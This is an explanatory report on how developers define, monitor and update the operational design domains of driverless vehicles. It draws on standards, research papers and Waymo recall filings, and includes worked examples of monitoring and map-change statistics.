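# Tracking the operational design domain of autonomous vehicles and resolving rare problems found only after deployment

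## What an operational design domain is and how a driverless car is released into it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which a developer designs an automated driving system (ADS): the kinds of road, places, speeds, weather, hours and traffic. The ADS is the hardware and software that do all the driving while engaged, from reading the sensors to steering and braking. Every driverless taxi now in service has an ODD, and the developer's evidence that the car is safe applies only inside it. Much of the work of running a driverless fleet is tracking the ODD after release and fixing dangerous behaviour that nobody saw in testing.

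SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. At Level 0 a human does all the driving, perhaps with help from warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 car controls either its steering or its speed, and a Level 2 car controls both, but at both levels the human must watch the road at all times. The term "automated driving system" (ADS) applies from Level 3 upward. A Level 3 system drives by itself in stated conditions and can request that a person in the driver's seat take over. A Level 4 system also works only in stated conditions, but it needs no human driver, so when it cannot continue it has to bring the car to a stable stop itself (a "minimal risk condition"). A Level 5 system would have no such limits and could drive anywhere a competent human could. Waymo, the Alphabet company that provides most of the American evidence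 on this subject, operates Level 4 robotaxis.

### Writing a domain down

The J3016 standard defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". These include "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard leaves "operating condition" and "restriction" undefined, so two engineering teams can interpret the same sentence differently.

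Shakeri's alternative starts with every attribute of the surroundings that matters to the car, such as road type or the presence of pedestrians. Each attribute $A_i$ has a set of possible values $D_i$. The *operational domain* is the set of all combinations of these values, $D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$. The ODD is the subset of those combinations in which engineers designed a particular vehicle to operate safely. Because this subset may be infinite, engineers describe it with an *ODD specification*, a finite list of statements that each contain an attribute, a comparison sign and a value. The car is inside its ODD at time $t$ and place $(x, y)$ when all the statements are true then and there.

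The worked example in the paper has three statements: the car may drive on motorways, pedestrians are prohibited there, and the car may travel at up to 60 km/h. Even in an example this small, translating a specification into a formula can easily change its meaning. Shakeri formalises the last statement as $A_3 < 60$, which excludes driving at exactly 60 km/h, although the English statement allows it.

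A real specification is much longer. One for an imaginary city taxi service might begin like this:

| Attribute | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Road type | City streets and main roads; no freeways |
| Posted speed limit | Up to 45 mph |
| Area | Inside a mapped boundary around the city |
| Rain | Up to 8 mm per hour |
| Time of day | 5 a.m. to 1 a.m. |
| Exclusions | Snow or ice; standing water across the lane; lanes closed for construction |

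The operator can check the area and the hour before sending a car out, and the speed limit is on the map. Rain is harder to check in advance, since a forecast covers a district and a cloudburst may cover only a few blocks. The exclusions in the last row can appear on a street within minutes, and often the first car to drive up to them is the first to detect them.

Engineers therefore also need a term for the conditions the vehicle is in at a given moment, which they call its *current operational domain*. These conditions change as the car drives and as the world around it changes. An *ODD exit* is the moment they leave the range of conditions that the developer fixed in advance as the ODD.

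A car can leave its operational design domain without crossing any boundary on a map. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, describes an example. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. Under the imaginary specification above, the road type, speed limit and area would still have been allowed, but the standing water would not.

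Waymo responded the same day by changing what it calls the "approved scope of operation", meaning where and when its cars may drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The filing doesn't include a full ODD specification, so it is unclear whether deep water was formally outside the domain before April 20. Waymo wrote that it was excluding "additional operating conditions", which suggests that some weather limits already existed but were too loose.

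### The life of a release

A developer approves a configuration for the road: one version of the software, on one type of vehicle with its particular sensors, for one ODD. Shakeri points out that the ODD changes whenever the sensors or design change, so approval of one configuration does not automatically apply to the next.

Development starts with the domain the company wants to serve. Engineers map the roads, collect driving data and train the software on it. Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, outlines its training method in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). A first round of training builds basic driving skill. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the software practises in simulated traffic and adjusts its decisions based on the outcomes. Pony AI regards this second round as the way to deal with the "long tail", the very many types of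 situation that are each rare but together too frequent to ignore.

Engineers then run each candidate version through simulated traffic, some of it rebuilt from recorded drives, and afterwards on test tracks and public roads with a specialist behind the wheel. Later, the cars drive with no one in the driver's seat, and after that they carry paying passengers. Waymo had driven autonomously on freeways for years before it offered freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025 (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). A company can also return to an earlier stage, as Waymo did in November 2026 when it stopped driverless freeway rides but kept testing on freeways with specialists in the driver's seat.

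In a review called release qualification, reviewers decide whether the configuration may go into service. They judge whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after all known mitigations are in place, is low enough. They do not expect the car to be free of faults. Some governments also make their own decision. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits and can restrict them.

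Companies usually release driverless cars gradually, which limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Waymo began gradually opening rides to people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities. Pony AI began a ride-hailing service in Zagreb in April 2026 and started carrying passengers there with nobody at the wheel in September, at first by invitation only.

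The last stages are monitoring and, sooner or later, an update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives dates for one pass through these stages, involving freeway construction zones. In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company's Field Safety Committee reviewed the events and restricted freeway driving until it had put operational changes in place. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. The engineers found that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo began sending out corrected software on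 June 16, and by June 29, six weeks after the May events, every car capable of driverless operation had it.

An update is itself a new release, and it may not fully fix the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in eleven more closed-lane incidents on freeways between October 1 and November 9, 2026. Constant updating also makes the safety record harder to judge. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT's AgeLab, told Sataua that today's technology may differ from the technology that drove many of the recorded miles.

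### What a software recall is

In US law, a recall is a formal procedure in which a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment files a report with NHTSA. The report describes the defect, the number of vehicles, the sequence of events and the remedy. If the remedy does not exist yet, the manufacturer still files the report and completes it later, as NHTSA told Waymo to do in its letter acknowledging the flood recall. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually software sent to the cars over the air rather than a repair in a workshop. Waymo owns all of the cars in its recalls, so it has no outside owners to notify.

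The procedure often comes after the repair. When Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), about cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again too early, every affected car already had the new software. Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, 2026, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It had finished the update for one of them on November 6. Five of the company's recalls compare as follows:

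| Problem | Date of filing | State of the fleet at filing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting off too early at a stopped school bus | December 10, 2025 | New software on all affected cars | NHTSA |
| Driving into flooded lanes on faster roads | May 6, 2026 | Tighter limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development | NHTSA |
| Entering freeway construction zones | July 2, 2026 | New software on all driverless cars | NHTSA |
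| Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | November 19, 2026 | Update complete | Claims Journal |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 19, 2026 | No driverless freeway trips; final remedy in development | Rivers |

None of the five recalls took the fleet out of service, but news reports sometimes get this wrong. An early version of WTVD's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 robotaxis off the road, which the broadcaster later corrected. The two recalls without a final remedy did narrow Waymo's operating range. In the closed-lane case, California had already barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets while continuing city service.

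The vehicle counts in these filings don't show how often a fault occurred. Waymo listed 3,871 vehicles in the construction-zone recall and put the share with the defect at 100%, although the filing describes only thirteen entries into construction zones. In a recall over a badly made part, only some of the cars have the defect, but cars that run the same software share its faults, so a single event on one street can lead to a recall of the whole fleet.

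### The present scale of service

Waymo said in November 2026 that it gives more than half a million rides a week. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 cars in October and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently every driverless car Waymo has in the country.

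The Chinese services are also large. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, though that total may include cars that still carry staff. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had a presence in 30 cities by October and drove about 34 million kilometres autonomously in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

Miles driven are a better measure of exposure to rare dangers than rides, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car can encounter a flooded road as easily as a full one, as one did on April 20. Waymo now adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to the headline of El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If a dangerous situation came up once in 10 million miles on average, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 830 years. Waymo's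 fleet would encounter it about five times a quarter. A fleet of 20,000 cars, each driven as much as the 4,000 in Waymo's October fleet, would encounter it about twice a week.

Some of these situations are hard to anticipate. The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer from view. Test engineers can simulate that scene once they have heard of it, but nobody has yet reported a great many similar scenes.

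After a developer approves a car for certain conditions, those conditions keep changing as crews close lanes, storms flood streets and cities alter roads. Testing before release cannot reveal every rare danger, so a deployed fleet will encounter some for the first time in traffic.

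## How a vehicle detects that it has left its design conditions

A driverless car has to check its conditions while it drives, because nobody can confirm in advance that a whole route will stay within its ODD. This check, called ODD monitoring, repeatedly compares the current operational domain with the ODD specification. If the two don't match, the car should change its behaviour or stop. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), the ODD began as a fixed description of where a system may operate, but researchers now increasingly use it to inform decisions during driving.

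### The check, step by step

The software first needs a value for every attribute in the specification. Some values come from a map or a clock, some from a weather feed, and some from the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The software then tests each value against the matching statement. For the imaginary city taxi described earlier, one pass on a wet evening might look like this:

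| Statement | Source of the value | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street or main road | Map and position | Main road | True |
| Posted limit up to 45 mph | Map, cameras | 40 mph | True |
| Inside the mapped boundary | Map and position | Inside | True |
| Rain up to 8 mm per hour | Rain sensor, weather feed | 6 mm per hour | True |
| Between 5 a.m. and 1 a.m. | Clock | 11:40 p.m. | True |
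| No standing water across the lane | Cameras, lidar | Water across the lane | False |

One false statement is enough to put the car outside its ODD. In Shakeri's notation, the specification is $\text{Spec} = S_1 \land S_2 \land \dots \land S_n$, where $\land$ means "and", and the current operational domain (COD) is a list of attribute values. Then

$$\text{COD} \in \text{ODD} \iff \mathcal{I}[\text{Spec}](\text{COD}) = \text{true}$$

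where $\mathcal{I}[\text{Spec}]$ is the function that returns true or false for a given list of values. In practice the list contains what the sensors measured, so a wrong reading gives a wrong answer even when the logic is perfect. Shakeri leaves open how to protect the check against measurement error.

The last step is to respond. Under the international standard ISO 34503, a car that reaches the border of its ODD must either hand over to a person who is ready to drive or begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, meant to bring it to a stop in a minimal risk condition. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires autonomous vehicles to have equipment that recognises their limits and starts such a manoeuvre automatically. Detection achieves little without the right response. The Waymo car in the April 2026 flood, for example, detected the water and slowed, but drove on.

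Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, examine what can happen when a car reaches the border of its operational design domain (ODD). The car may detect the border early enough for a planned handover, for example to a remote operator, or it may detect the border and start to stop. It may also cross the border without detecting it. The car might then drive normally for some time, which makes the problem easy to overlook. But engineers also designed the stopping manoeuvre for conditions inside the ODD, so if a component fails now, nobody can guarantee that the car will stop safely. Brettin and colleagues classify this state as "fail-unsafe".

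Even prompt detection can come too late. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer, uses the example of a car following another on a highway. German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h, and they leave more room in rain. An automated car calculates its gap from assumptions about braking. When rain starts, the car must assume weaker braking, and a gap that was safe a moment ago becomes too short. The paper therefore sets one threshold for the car's remaining ability to brake if the car ahead makes an emergency stop, and another for the time it needs to restore a safe gap. These thresholds determine whether the car may keep driving or must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre.

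### Forecasting an exit

A few seconds' notice would help in both situations. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, propose forecasting each ODD attribute a short time ahead. For the car's own position, ordinary physics may be enough. For other attributes they use statistical models, of which the simplest is

$$G_t = F_t + V_t, \qquad F_t = F_{t-1} + W_t$$

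Here $F_t$ is the true value of an attribute at step $t$, such as the intensity of the rain, and it drifts by a random amount $W_t$ at each step. The sensor reading $G_t$ is the true value plus measurement noise $V_t$. Given all the data up to now, $D_t$, the model yields a probability distribution for the reading $k$ steps ahead. The software can then calculate

$$\Pr(G_{t+k} \notin \mathcal{G} \mid D_t)$$

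which is the probability that the reading will fall outside the permitted range $\mathcal{G}$. If this probability exceeds a first threshold, the software issues a standard warning. If it exceeds a second, higher threshold, the warning is critical.

In this example, the taxi's rain limit is 8 mm per hour, the current estimate is 6, and the forecast covers ten steps of half a second each. The forecast horizon comes from an example in the paper, and the other numbers are invented. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.8 mm per hour after one step and 1.4 after ten, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.6% half a second from now and about 8% five seconds from now. With thresholds of 5% for a standard warning and 20% for a critical one, the software would issue a standard warning. If the estimate rose to 7, the five-second chance would be about 24% and the warning would be critical,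 although the rain was still within the limit.

This simple model doesn't model trends. It always forecasts that the rain will stay roughly as it is, with growing uncertainty, so it suits attributes that change gradually. It can't forecast a flooded lane around a bend. For abrupt changes, Ríos Insua and colleagues add a test that raises an alert if the previous forecast made a new reading very unlikely.

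The method is designed for cars with a person available to take over, so its forecast horizon has to cover at least that person's reaction time plus a margin. A driverless taxi instead needs enough time to stop. At 45 mph it travels about 100 metres in five seconds, and stopping at a moderate braking rate of 4 metres per second squared also takes about five seconds. A five-second forecast would therefore leave almost no time to find a good place to stop.

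### When a fault shrinks the domain

The permitted conditions also depend on the state of the car. *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell's thesis at the University of Waterloo, proposes that the car hold a representation of its ODD and modify it during the drive according to what its systems can currently do. The part of the ODD that remains available after a fault is called the restricted operational domain. Brettin and colleagues describe the standard example, a sensor failure that reduces the car's detection range. The car can still drive, but only in some of the conditions it was designed for.

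A car that reacts in time $t$ and brakes at rate $a$ needs a distance of $vt + v^2/2a$ to stop from speed $v$. With a reaction time of half a second and the same moderate braking as before, a car that detects obstacles 60 metres away can stop in time from 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph. If dirt on a sensor halves the range to 30 metres, the highest safe speed falls to about 30 mph. Faster roads then fall outside the permitted domain, even though the roads haven't changed, because a car driving that slowly would endanger the traffic behind it.

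Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, summarise an architecture that Colwell and co-workers proposed for detecting when a car has left its design conditions. Health monitors report on the car's components. A manager program turns these reports into current restrictions, a monitor program checks that the car is operating within them, and a supervisor program selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Nolte and colleagues note that the design leaves for later work how the restrictions should influence ordinary driving decisions. They want the car to adapt its tactics to its remaining abilities, for instance by choosing slower roads. Since tactical decisions can take seconds, they also think a separate, much faster fallback may be necessary for critical errors.

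### A safety argument for leaving the domain

A developer has to show that this machinery works well enough. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The argument's main claim is that a truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. Loba and colleagues accept that exits will happen, because nobody can fully specify an open road environment in advance.

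The main claim depends on several narrower ones:

- The truck determines the value of each relevant attribute correctly. This splits into one claim about road type and another about snowfall.
- The software compares those values with the permitted conditions and correctly classifies an exit as an exit.
- Once the software has classified an exit, the truck actually carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

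The general template that Loba and colleagues started with lacked the last claim, so they added it for this case. They take the omission as a sign that the template needs repair. The gap is easy to overlook because an argument about monitoring can seem complete once the monitor gives the right answer.

Evidence gathered for each claim before release may not hold in service. For the snowfall claim, Loba and colleagues suggest tracking the detector's false-negative rate, the share of real heavy snowfalls that it misses. This rate is a safety performance indicator, a measured quantity that refutes a particular claim when it crosses a set threshold. A high rate would mean that trucks kept driving in snow they could not handle instead of starting the manoeuvre that should protect them.

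When the rate crosses its threshold, engineers look for the cause. They may conclude that the original assumptions were wrong and adjust the threshold. Otherwise they might narrow the ODD or change the sensors, then revise the argument to match. Adjusting the threshold takes the least work but is also the easiest option to misuse, because it can restore a claim without making any truck safer. The example gives no figure for an acceptable miss rate. Measuring the rate requires an independent record of snowfall, perhaps from weather stations or human review of video, because a detector's log doesn't show the snow it missed.

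### Misses and false alarms

A monitor needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a low miss rate. Because vehicles rarely leave their ODD, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving lie outside the ODD. A detector that catches 95% of those 100 minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 99,900 produces 95 correct alarms and about 999 false ones. About 91% of its alarms are false, and the car gets an alarm roughly every hour and a half. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

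These false alarms trigger unnecessary fallbacks, which are themselves a hazard in dense traffic (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026, *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*). A developer who makes the detector more sensitive so that it misses fewer departures from the design conditions will usually get more of these fallbacks.

Detection is also harder when conditions hover around a limit. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a system that may operate only below 90% humidity. On a day when humidity is close to that limit, the car could leave and re-enter its ODD many times. One remedy is to respond only when an alarm persists. If the detector in the example above had to raise an alarm in two successive checks of the same conditions, and its errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 999 to about 10, while misses would rise from 5 to about 10. However, the errors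 are unlikely to be independent, since a dirty lens affects successive readings. Waiting also delays the response to a real exit. Shakeri leaves the treatment of such time intervals to future work. The J3016 standard gives some leeway, because a brief spell outside the ODD after a sudden change in the weather does not necessarily count as an exit.

Ünal and colleagues, some of whom work at Volkswagen, tested whether general-purpose AI models that process images and text could serve as ODD sensors. With such models, engineers could add a new condition without training a new detector. The team collected ten photographs for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs, surface damage and types of weather. GPT-4o identified the right concept in 40% of the images when given one long list of labels, and in 73% when the team split the task among five specialised prompts with step-by-step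 instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73%. On weather alone, the three stronger models scored between 69% and 77%.

Ünal and colleagues judge this too low for a sensor on board a car, but good enough for work such as checking a route beforehand, where people can catch the errors. In the example of 100,000 minutes, a detector with that hit rate would miss 27 of the 100 minutes outside the ODD. A second test, on street photographs with simpler labels, also measured false detections. Gemini found 98% of the objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92% of the objects, and 18% of its detections were wrong. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

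### Why the monitor can fail

Even if the car evaluates its specification correctly, the specification may omit a relevant condition. Shakeri describes a "permissive assumption", under which a specification allows every value of any attribute it does not mention. If the engineers of the imaginary taxi had forgotten standing water, every remaining line of the table above would be true and the monitor would report that the car was inside its ODD. Engineers cannot complete the list just by thinking harder, because the range of possible conditions has no clear end. Brettin and colleagues mention floods and forest fires as conditions that even most human drivers often cannot handle.

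A car may also be unable to measure an attribute that the specification mentions. Shakeri's example is smoke in the air. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give a clearer case from aviation in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They built monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Their ODD requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, but the data that came with each image gave the aircraft's position and angle and not the weather, so their ODD monitor checked only those two attributes. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, the monitor could not detect it.

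The hardest problem to fix is that people write the specification in terms such as "rain" and "night", while a learned component works on arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that conditions which are difficult for people, such as fog, need not be difficult for the component. The component may also fail in a scene that looks easy to people. The paper includes an example of street art that an image-recognition system classified as a bus. Ryan and McDermid think that refining the human description and testing against it more thoroughly would fix some gaps but could also create false confidence.

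*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the same gap in terms of regions. Engineers build a model of the ODD from data, and because the model is only approximate, it does not adequately cover some conditions inside the ODD. A car in one of these conditions passes every test in its specification, but its perception may be unreliable.

The runway experiment gives a measure of how far the categories can diverge. Dario and colleagues first checked the 12,212 synthetic training images in a public dataset against the ODD, and only about 64% were inside it. They removed the rest before training. They then compared a monitor based on the ODD with one that looked for images unlike the training data, judging by properties such as brightness, and another that looked for unusual values inside the network. Per 1,000 test images, the results were:

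| Monitor | Network errors caught | Network errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| ODD limits | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Unlike the training data | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Unusual values inside the network | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

The network made errors on 20% of all images and on 22% of those the ODD monitor rejected, so crossing the human-defined limits barely predicted whether the network would fail. The monitor of internal values was more informative, since 38% of its rejections were real errors. Together, the two monitors caught about half of the errors and unnecessarily rejected nearly a third of all images, which Dario and colleagues consider inadequate for a safety-critical system. These figures support Ryan and McDermid's suspicion, but they come from one small network and one ODD defined mainly by geometry, so they should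 not be applied to cars.

The monitor that compares images with the training data can reject images unnecessarily. When the researchers added the mildest level of random noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was still right on 68% of them.

Ryan and McDermid propose working in the other direction, by starting with the trained component, finding out where it performs well, and translating the result into terms that safety engineers can use. They are unsure how feasible this is. Engineers would also need to repeat the process after retraining the component, because retraining can change the conditions in which it works.

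### Deriving the domain from data

A less ambitious approach starts from recorded operating conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. Around every point $x_i$ they place a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these into one score for any new condition $x$:

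$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two recorded points give a new condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and all others are too far away to matter, its combined score is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The condition counts as inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues used held-out data to set the threshold so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of valid conditions, for example 10%. If engineers already know that certain conditions are outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby bell curves until each of those conditions scores below a fixed cap.

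The resulting region can follow the data closely and leave out combinations of values that never occur together. The researchers tested this on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system by removing one region of conditions. The simplest alternative, the smallest convex shape around all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in the removed region. The new method accepted 4%, and 0.6% when it was also given the removed points as known exclusions. Because the score falls smoothly, a developer could also define graded warning zones before the limit.

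The method was cautious in the main aviation tests. More than 99% of the conditions it accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the threshold for a 10% budget, it recognised only 59% of the valid test conditions for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain. A robotaxi with such a monitor might often stop in conditions it could handle.

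Christensen and colleagues state that their region describes where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a fleet's records contained many drives through standing water, and nobody had marked them as out of bounds, the method would place standing water inside the ODD. It also uses only attributes that somebody chose to record, so it cannot account for one that everybody overlooked. The researchers present the result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, to be used alongside expert knowledge. They have not yet tested how well the method handles wrongly labelled data, or service conditions that drift from those in the recordings.

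## How the operating environment changes after release and how the changes are tracked

The streets a developer mapped and tested on before release keep changing while the cars are in service. Sometimes the world changes while the ODD specification stays the same. Sometimes the developer widens the specification to cover more places or conditions, and sometimes a failure reveals that the specification omitted something important. Developers learn of each kind of change differently and have to update different things in response.

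### When the world changes inside the domain

The imaginary city taxi described earlier may drive on city streets and main roads. That description stays true when the city repaints a junction, a new type of delivery vehicle appears or the school term starts, but each of these changes the driving task. Phil Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* lists local examples such as school drop-off on the first day of term, road closures for foot races, and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light goes green. Koopman's team also found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones.

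A situation can also become more common without being new. Op den Camp and de Gelder, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, describe a way to estimate risk in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Written as a sum over all scenarios $s$ in the ODD, it is

$$R = \sum_{s} E_s \, P_s \, C_s$$

where $E_s$ is how often the scenario occurs, $P_s$ is the probability of a crash when it does, and $C_s$ is the severity of that crash. If a scenario contributes 2% of the total and becomes five times as common, the total rises by 8%, although neither the software nor the specification has changed. Op den Camp and de Gelder would estimate $E_s$ from data that vehicles upload continuously, so the estimate can follow such shifts.

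Signs of change inside the domain include clusters of hard braking in one area and disagreements between the map and the sensors. Sensors cannot detect a new traffic law, however, so someone at the company has to read it. A new road layout requires a map update, while new types of clothing or vehicles may require new training data. Both kinds of change may require new tests, and the company needs to review any claim in the safety argument that relied on the old conditions. The ODD specification can often stay the same.

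### When the developer widens the domain

A company deliberately changes the operational design domain (ODD) when it opens service in a new city, permits driving in snow or raises the speed limit. Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes three reasons for such changes. A company may start with a small ODD and expand it, take a system from one region to another, or move it into a different field of use, for example from warehouses to public roads. A new field of use can also bring different safety rules.

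Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, write the widened domain as a union:

$$\text{ODD}_{\text{new}} = \text{ODD}_{\text{old}} \cup \text{ODD}_{\text{extension}}$$

The extension can be larger than it sounds, because each new condition combines with the existing ones. For example, a simplified domain with four road types, three levels of light and three kinds of weather has 36 combinations. Permitting snow as a fourth kind of weather adds 12 more, since the car may now meet snow on every road type at every level of light. The formula also leaves the original domain unchanged, but retraining the software for snow may change how it behaves on dry roads too.

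A developer that decides to expand into a new place doesn't have to detect the change, but finding out what the new place contains is hard. In ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the standard for describing ODDs, *target operational domain* is a separate term for the conditions where the system will be deployed. For example, Denver's target domain includes snow even if a company's ODD doesn't. The developer has to compare the two before deployment, and if the target domain contains conditions outside the ODD, the system needs measures to deal with them. Widening the ODD usually affects the map, the training data, the tests and the safety argument, and it may need a regulator's approval.

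### When the specification was incomplete

ISO 34503 states that no ODD definition is exhaustive in practice. Weyns and Andersson add that every system has an ODD, written down or not, because the system's design determines where it works.

In *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), Koopman gives examples of conditions that an ODD specification can omit. Designers may consider only smooth concrete and overlook cobblestones, or they may not anticipate groups of 10 or 20 people running in formation near a military base. By contrast, if the specification excludes snow, a snowy day in Las Vegas is a rare but foreseen event that counts as an ordinary ODD exit.

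Engineers usually discover a missing condition through a failure that the listed conditions don't explain. They then need to add the condition to their vocabulary before they can label training data or count tests for it.

### A common vocabulary

Engineers call an organised list of such conditions a *taxonomy*. ISO 34503 sorts them under three headings:

- Scenery elements do not move from their place, for example junctions, road surfaces and temporary road structures. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery.
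- Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and radio connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

Shakeri objects to the name "ODD taxonomy" because the taxonomy describes the wider operational domain from which a developer selects its ODD. The distinction is useful for tracking change because a new kind of junction belongs in the taxonomy, while whether the car may drive through it is a separate decision.

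BSI, the British standards body, now offers *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), a guide to applying the standard. In April 2025, ASAM (2025), a standards association for vehicle development, released OpenODD, which provides a machine-readable data model for ODDs with rules that include or exclude conditions. Engineers can store a specification as a spreadsheet or a structured text file, and they can use the same model to describe both the target domain and the current one. A program can then list the differences between two versions of a specification.

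ASAM wants an ODD definition to remain valid throughout the vehicle's lifetime. For a robotaxi that gets frequent software updates and moves into new cities, this is probably only realistic if the definition is a series of dated versions. Even a good vocabulary for describing the ODD provides no way to detect changes, and ISO 34503 explicitly leaves out requirements for monitoring the attributes it lists.

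### How quickly maps go out of date

Road layout is the part of the environment where researchers have measured change best. Many driverless cars carry a high-definition map, which records lanes, crossings and signs in fine detail. Lambert and Hays (2021), in *Trust, but Verify*, used records from the fleet of Argo AI, a former self-driving company, to estimate how often such maps become wrong. They divided six American cities into squares of 30 by 30 metres and counted permanent changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings in squares that the fleet had visited at least five times in five months. Their estimates differed about tenfold between cities:

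| City | Squares changed in five months, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

Lambert and Hays estimate a chance of about 1 in 18,000 that the map square a car is driving through has changed. If each square holds 30 metres of road, that is one encounter every 340 miles or so. At the same rate, a fleet adding 50 million miles a quarter, as Waymo's does, would have about 150,000 encounters a quarter. The real figure depends on how quickly a company corrects its map. The study also left out temporary changes, which Lambert and Hays say are far more frequent in cities, and it did not cover highways.

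Software that compares the map with sensor data is still weak at spotting these changes. In *RTMap*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their system on Lambert and Hays's recordings, using added and removed crossings. It correctly classified 48.9% of the changed cases and 66.0% of the unchanged ones, compared with 40.0% and 68.2% for the 2021 method. The newer system averaged 57.4% over both classes, compared with 50% for guessing. Du and colleagues consider it well suited to flagging possible changes for a further check, but that seems too favorable because it missed about half of the changed cases.

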